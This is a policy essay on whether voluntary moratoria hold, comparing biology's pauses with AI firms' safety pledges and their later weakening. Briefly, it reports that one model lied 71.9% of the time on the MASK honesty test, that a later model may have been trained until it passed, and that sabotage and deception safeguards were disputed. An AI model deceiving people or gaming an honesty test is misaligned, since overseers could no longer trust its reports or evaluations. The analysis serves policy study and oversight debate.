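Whether one company could gain a permanent lead is the hardest thing to measure in advance. If rivals keep matching the leader within months, they can still punish a breach, and a repeated game is a reasonable model of the agreement. A lead that kept growing after AI took over most of the leader's research would be a warning that rivals would soon be unable to punish a breach and that the model would no longer apply.

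## Have biologists' moratoria held?

Biologists have agreed to hold back from certain work on recombinant DNA, bird flu, human embryos and mirror bacteria, even though a rival who kept working might publish first. Nobody has found a breach of the recombinant DNA moratorium or the bird flu pause, and nobody appears to be trying to make mirror bacteria. The norm against gene-edited babies lasted less than three years before a scientist in China broke it.

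### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg stopped one of his own experiments before he asked other biologists to stop theirs. He was joining DNA from a tumour virus to other DNA, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the product might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Other researchers continued their work, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.

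In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The first was making plasmids that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for caution.

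The 11 signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, so the best-known voluntary moratorium in science began with a request for official rules. Several signatories, including Cohen and Boyer, led the field. Other scientists probably found it easier to wait because their strongest competitors had stopped.

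The National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Sundaram writes more cautiously that scientists kept to it as far as anyone can know. Nobody inspected laboratories, and nobody in the West could have seen inside the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed that the work should resume under strict precautions, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, came to regret the whole exercise. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh recalls him complaining that his colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

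NIH's 1976 guidelines assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. Riskier experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were small, and NIH relaxed the rules.

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, thought they had reduced the issue to a technical problem with a technical fix. Critics noted that only one bioethicist attended, and Sundaram asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall stricter regulation from outside. The narrow agenda surely made agreement easier, but it left the question of altering human embryos to a later generation, who found it much harder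 to settle.

The guidelines had force because NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold support from anyone who ignored them. A summary from NIH (2026) still calls them a "term and condition of award". NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, which would bind laboratories in the same way. According to the National Library of Medicine, Congress passed none of the laws proposed in the 1970s to regulate the research. In 1977, however, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH rules compulsory for every laboratory within its limits, including private ones.

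NIH had no guidelines to enforce during the moratorium, but biologists depended on it for future grants, and the National Research Council had endorsed the letter. It is hard to say how many would have waited without either influence.

The guidelines came under more pressure once the work became commercially valuable. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had misunderstood the rules, and they destroyed the material. In 1978 a rival team from Harvard flew to a military laboratory in England to get the containment the rules required for work on the human gene. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University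 of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his grants. Most researchers complied despite the commercial pressure, a few did not, and NIH could punish those it caught.

### Bird flu

The two laboratories whose H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets in 2011 both had NIH money. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of the experiments, and a public row followed. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their policies.

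The researchers kept extending the pause until it had lasted a year. Meanwhile, the advisory board changed its mind and both journals published the research. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over in countries that had decided how to regulate the work. Laboratories in the United States or with American funding still had to wait for the US government, which published its funding rules the following month.

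No breach came to light, and the researchers waited six times as long as they had promised, which supports the case for voluntary agreements. But a flu researcher who broke the pause would have angered public funders, who were then deciding whether to support such work at all. The researchers also chose when to end the pause, so nobody learned what they would have done if it had lasted longer than they were willing to wait.

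After 2013 the main restraint in the United States came from the government. A series of American policies on gain-of-function research followed the scientists' pause (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop such work voluntarily. NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when a system for reviewing proposals case by case was ready.

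Filippa Lentzos of King's College London doubts that everyone stopped. She told Zadeh that many papers appeared as soon as the pause ended, and that "it seemed like work had continued in the background". Her suspicion is reasonable but unproven. NIH had exempted some projects, other funders could pay for similar work, and some of the papers may have described experiments finished before the pause began.

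Another weakness was that enforcement could depend on researchers' own reports. In 2016 NIH decided that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance's grant-funded work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the funding pause, on condition that the researchers would stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than expected. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. (The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.) In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. A funder can thus impose a severe penalty, but in this case it took years.

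President Trump ordered a new funding pause in May 2025. Violators could lose federal life-sciences grants for five years, and officials had 120 days to arrange a permanent policy, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials took more than a year, and the White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July. It replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

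The new policy forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it to evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban. A single independent board reviews borderline cases and may audit, each year, up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say a project is harmless.

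Under the policy, universities that take federal life-sciences money must also report dangerous research funded by others. Companies that take no such money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research would require a new statute, according to the policy.

A strong enforcer can also stop the wrong work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the US government had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the new policy's vague wording could make it too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safer facilities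 and training. Officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that suspended projects had to wait until agencies finished their guidance.

These complaints support the case for voluntary agreements in one respect. The flu researchers of 2012 named one virus and one kind of experiment, and everyone in the field knew what they meant. A government that wants to cover every pathogen has to write a much broader definition, which may hinder tuberculosis research.

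### Gene-edited babies

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it fairly easy to change the DNA of a human embryo. That December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had also signed the Berg letter, chaired the organising committee. The committee stated that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. It said that laboratory research on embryos could continue.

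This norm had no signatories or end date, and the committee did not say who would decide whether society had reached a consensus. In 2017 the American academies published a report suggesting that clinical trials for serious diseases might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. A scientist who wanted to go ahead could read these documents as a list of requirements and claim to have met them.

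In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Chinese investigators said his team had forged an ethics approval. He had raised his own money, so he didn't need approval from a public funder, the restraint that had mattered most in the 1970s. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some tried to talk him out of it, but none raised the alarm publicly.

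He Jiankui was attracted partly by the publicity and, according to Zadeh, expected his work to lead to a Nobel Prize. Colleagues condemned the work and leading journals would not publish his paper, but the children had already been born.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China had rules against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to use a general law on medical practice. Since March 2021 the criminal law has prohibited implanting edited embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

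The scandal led some scientists to ask for something firmer than a norm. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 other researchers and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for governments to declare a moratorium on gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country would then decide for itself whether to allow them, after giving notice and consulting the public. Three months later the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, and Russia's health ministry said doing so would be premature. In 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium.

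Many countries already prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies did so, some with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do this since 2015, through a clause that it has to keep renewing.

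Investors have nevertheless become interested. By late 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards editing genes in embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first establish whether the technique could be made safe. Press reports said that founders had looked at countries with looser laws. Such a company does not need a public grant or a paper in *Nature*, so the informal pressures that restrain academic biologists have little effect on it.

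Nobody has announced the birth of a gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's experiment. The professional norm failed quickly on its own and seems to have worked better with the support of criminal law in several countries, although the medical risks may also have deterred doctors and parents.

### Mirror bacteria

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy began supporting biosecurity research at MIT the same year, including research on the dangers of mirror life. Kate Adamala, a biochemist on the team funded by the foundation, told Zadeh that she changed her mind gradually.

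On 12 December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The 38, who included two Nobel laureates, asked funders not to support attempts to make mirror bacteria. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent such attempts. Adamala and Glass, who co-wrote the warning, told fellow synthetic biologists in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that making artificial cells was worthwhile but mirror bacteria were not worth the risk.

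Adamala and some of her co-authors gave up a goal they had pursued for years, which makes their warning more credible, but that goal was still out of reach. Biologists cannot yet make all the parts of a mirror cell, and nobody has assembled a living cell even from ordinary parts, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when scientists raised the alarm.

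Scientists have since discussed the danger at the Institut Pasteur, as the *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) records, and at an American workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). They planned to discuss limits again in Singapore in autumn 2026. Several funders in the United States have gone further and refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal money for creating mirror organisms, although it mentions them only in a footnote. Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against the work itself.

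The restraint on mirror bacteria is therefore no longer purely voluntary for American laboratories with federal grants. Lentzos thinks a halt needs "something with teeth" and would look to funders and journals to provide it, though she says they could stop only legitimate research. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, similarly proposes that research funders use an existing compact to restrict money for high-risk mirror biology. Others want to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention or limit the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell.

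The hardest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has worked towards one for a decade and wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away. A mirror ribosome could help chemists find new drugs, but John Glass, who co-wrote the warning about mirror life, told Zadeh that it would also shorten the 10 to 30 years that most experts expect mirror life to take. Zhu has warned against hasty bans. Sebastian Oehm, another co-author, argues for setting the limit well before the final step, because if it were set just short of disaster, even a small violation would put the world at risk.

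Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous at all. The biochemists Andrew Ellington and David Perrin give different reasons. Ellington thinks the bacteria would struggle to find food and face fierce competition from natural organisms. Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror-image proteins provoked strong immune responses, and to antibiotics that work regardless of handedness. Oehm and his co-authors reply that mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that even slow growth would add up if nothing ate them.

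The present restraint depends on the outcome of this argument. If new experiments persuaded most researchers that the immune system could cope with mirror bacteria, some would probably want to be the first to build a mirror cell. The assurance game, in which each laboratory holds back as long as the others do, would then become a race. The race might be harmless if the experiments were right.

A breach would be hard to detect early, because laboratories use the same techniques to make mirror molecules for medicine. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life. Detecting a finished organism might help after an escape, but it would not reveal a laboratory still assembling the parts.

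### Comparing the cases

The table gives rough judgements, except for the known breaches.

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Gene-edited babies | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories able to do the work | Dozens | Dozens | Probably hundreds | None yet |
| Commercial value | Small in 1974, very large soon after | Small | Potentially large | Small for organisms, larger for molecules |
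| Visibility of a breach | Low until publication | Low until publication | High once somebody announces a birth | Low in the early stages |
| Closeness of the benefit | Months to a few years | Months | A year or two | 10 to 30 years |
| Main backing | Public funding | Public funding and journals | National laws, some without penalties in 2018 | Funders' refusals |
| Known breach | None | None | One experiment, 2018 | None |

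Somebody broke the norm on embryos, which covered the most laboratories and which a researcher could gain from breaking, personally and soon. The recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses covered small fields in which most researchers relied on public money. Both pauses were also narrow in scope and had a review planned within months. This fits the theory of repeated games quite well, since researchers in a small field keep dealing with each other.

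Visibility fits the pattern less well. A live birth is about the most visible breach possible, but this did not deter He Jiankui, who wanted the world to know and expected a prize. Visibility deters researchers only if they expect disapproval or punishment. An evaluator embedded in an AI company would have the same limitation if investors rewarded the company for whatever the evaluator reported.

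Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Small fields also tended to have a common funder, and embryo editing had private money and vague rules as well as a near-term benefit. A critic could attribute the failure of 2018 to any of these, or to one unusually ambitious man.

The pattern suggests that scientists in a small field can voluntarily stop a well-defined experiment for about a year, at least when their funders approve. It gives little reason to rely on a promise alone where many laboratories could soon profit from breaking it. Frontier AI companies are few, like the gene-splicing laboratories of 1974, but their rewards are large and immediate, and they have no common funder that could withdraw its money.

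### What an unbroken pause can prove

A moratorium may have been broken even if nobody found a breach. Suppose a moratorium had a 50% chance of holding, and a secret breach had a 30% chance of being discovered. If no breach is discovered, the chance that everyone complied rises only from 50% to about 59%. Nobody searched for violations in 1974 or 2012, so the chance of discovery may have been lower than 30%.

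Scientists are also more likely to propose a moratorium when they think colleagues will accept it, and historians are more likely to remember one that succeeded. Counting only the famous moratoria would therefore miss failures such as the 1939 appeal that Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares with Berg's. That year, a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort soon collapsed. Physicists in the United States kept their results secret more successfully once the war had begun.

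A short pause may also end before it becomes a serious burden. Biologists who defer an experiment for seven months can fill much of that time with planning, grant applications and teaching. If they resume work as soon as waiting becomes difficult, they will never break their promise, and observers will learn little about how they would behave under a longer one. A promise not to make mirror bacteria is the extreme example, because nobody can make them yet.

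The pauses still had some value. Berg's moratorium gave biologists time to write precautions before the technique spread, which would have been useful even if a few people had cheated.

### Harder tests

Laboratories may still have some of the missing evidence in their records. NIH could ask those that published gain-of-function papers in 2018 and 2019 when they did the experiments and who funded them, with an amnesty for anyone who had broken the funding pause. If nearly all the work predated the pause or had an exemption, Lentzos's suspicion would look wrong. If much of it continued quietly with other funding, the pause would have changed how the research was funded without stopping it.

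The embryo start-ups offer a better test of voluntary restraint, because they have private money and could find a country without a clear law. If they all waited until the conditions set in 2015 were met, and let outsiders verify that they had waited, supporters of voluntary agreements would have their first good example from a field with commercial value. A single pregnancy in a permissive country would strengthen the case for international rules.

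The main test of voluntary restraint on mirror life will come when a laboratory can finish a mirror ribosome. By then the researchers will have spent years on it, drug companies may want it, and rivals may be close behind. If laboratories stopped at that point even though their funders would have let them continue, that would be much stronger evidence that voluntary moratoria hold than anything in the record so far. If only the laboratories with American federal grants stopped, the funder would deserve most of the credit.

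## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

Between 2023 and mid-2026, AI companies promised to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft, publish what they learned and stop development in an extreme case. Unlike most of the biologists who paused their experiments, the companies made these promises about products they were competing to sell. The leading companies have done much of the testing and publishing. None of them announced in that period that it had stopped developing a model because a promise required it to, and several weakened the promises that might eventually have required them to stop.

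### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

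*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments, which it splits into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal a model. A company earned one point for each indicator if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024, and nothing otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, before the whole team discussed the rest. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half, so the wording of the promises left a good deal to interpretation.

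The 16 companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who find flaws and 17% for securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their promises. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undercut them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although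 the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

### Is silence a breach?

The study measured what outsiders could confirm, so a score of 17% does not show that companies left their models unguarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories barely develop models at all, so they had few weights to guard. Real compliance may have been higher than the score, or lower if companies described security programmes that they ran badly.

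Secrecy still weakens a voluntary agreement, because rivals have little reason to believe a company is keeping its promises if it doesn't disclose how. At least one company met each of the three security indicators using public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

Public reporting is a fairer test, because a company that promises to publish and doesn't has broken its word. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google described the release as experimental, which is a weak excuse for a model that the public could already use, and published a card about three weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research model weeks late, and that critics found Meta's report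 on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Still, the companies did publish, and the delays lasted only weeks.

Even perfect scores would not show that the White House commitments had changed what companies do. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies mostly promised to do what they were already doing.

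### The Seoul promise to stop

The White House commitments did not require anyone to hold back a dangerous model, but the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made a year later, did. The UK government announced in May 2024, at the start of an AI summit in Seoul, that 16 companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to them. Four more joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

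*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. xAI's was only a draft, so 11 of the 20 signatories had a finished framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework. All the leading American developers did publish, but this is a poor record overall, because writing a document is far easier than delaying a model.

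The frameworks also differ on when a company would stop developing or deploying a model, although every signatory promised in Seoul to set conditions for both. In a December 2025 update, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

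Even those six left themselves room for judgement. OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached its "High" capability threshold until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Meta would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and nobody could reduce the danger. In both cases the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Seoul text also allowed the companies' approaches to "evolve" as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore weaken its promise to stop and still argue that it had kept the agreement.

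### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, one company's safeguards may prevent very little extra harm. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developer is dangerous whatever the first one has done. The clause also gives the least careful company influence over everyone else's standards, since one reckless release could lower them across the industry if the others need only stay a little safer than the worst.

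Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained conditions for stopping both development and deployment. One reviewer said the frameworks commonly allow a company to apply its rules less strictly if competitors do not apply similar ones.

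### Anthropic's revision of 2026

Anthropic made the most important change. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

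Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

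Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

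The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably capable models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not commit the company to delay when a careless rival is level with it or close behind, even though waiting would hurt the company most in that situation.

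Anthropic used to promise restraint whatever its rivals did, and now promises it mainly when they show restraint too. This is a reasonable strategy in an assurance game, but the condition covers all the relevant competitors, so doubts about one company are enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If every company adopted the same rule, none would have to show restraint until somebody could verify what the others were doing. The revision, made by a company that wanted voluntary restraint to work, is therefore some of the best evidence for the mandate and mixed views.

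It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it published its reasons for doing so. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones continue, had not yet arisen. But many people had understood the original policy as a firm commitment. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments the company abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Even if withdrawing a promise breaks no rule, rivals get very little assurance from one that a company can withdraw before it becomes burdensome.

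Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has described another weakness in it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, a company that judges whether its systems have crossed its own thresholds is tempted to say no when saying yes would mean a pause, and the temptation grows with the length of the pause. An outside evaluator would remove much of that temptation, provided the company did not choose and pay the evaluator.

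Anthropic had also made smaller changes. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its next security standard to a model, it dropped the requirement that the standard protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may well be right, but the timing shows why outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company changed a rule to correct it or because the change was convenient.

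Later revisions mostly added clarity or oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic stated explicitly that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### The July 2026 index

For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also received the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, although a reviewer complained that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

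The grades depend heavily on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and it had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their weights and let customers add their own controls.

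A more sympathetic panel might have given several companies a B, but it would have found it harder to dispute that the pledges to pause had become weaker. Anyone can compare the old and new documents, and Anthropic explained its own change at length. The index is much better evidence of what companies have promised than of how safe their models are.

The institute also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Each did so on the condition that well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify.

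### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, compares what AI companies do with what their frameworks require. Gallagher describes the group's main findings, which are about four companies.

xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. Under the framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with coding models, because they often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. It may really have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed.

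In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project says that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model at that level, and that OpenAI released this one without them. OpenAI denies this. It told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the model had completed its full testing process and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI says the extra safeguards apply only to a model that can also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and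 did not find them ambiguous.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said that it had also done further tests, which confirmed that the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start.

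Critics of Anthropic object to weak promises rather than broken ones. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, the company wrote a separate, much less detailed document to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Anthropic openly describes the separate document as its way of meeting such requirements. A law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for what companies must promise gives even a careful company a reason to promise less.

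The case against xAI is the strongest, because it involves a published number and a published score. The case against Google depends on which model was running, and Google could settle that by releasing its records. The dispute with OpenAI is about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI wrote. OpenAI should have clarified the sentence before releasing the model, because a company that interprets its own rules afterward can nearly always conclude that it followed them.

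A watchdog reports the cases that look bad, so these four cases cannot be used to estimate how often companies comply. They do show that nobody had the authority to settle such a dispute before a release. California's attorney general could still penalise OpenAI if it broke the law, but the office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic says its original policy forced it to build better safeguards. To meet its standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on this level of protection in May 2025 and says the cost to the company was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy, and some companies later built similar classifiers. This is good evidence for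 Amodei's race to the top, at least for precautions a company can afford.

Anthropic has also kept promises that it could have quietly dropped. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of any future model that was clearly more capable. It published a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had judged that the model did not cross the threshold for requiring one. In 2024, it disclosed minor lapses that outsiders would probably never have found, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

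Government testers have gained access to models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Of the 16 companies, only these two earned Wang and colleagues' point for sharing non-public information with the government. Later that year the American institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025 American government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day.

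These agreements gave outside testers no power to delay a launch. Their tests may also come late. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. This leaves the risks of that early use largely unassessed.

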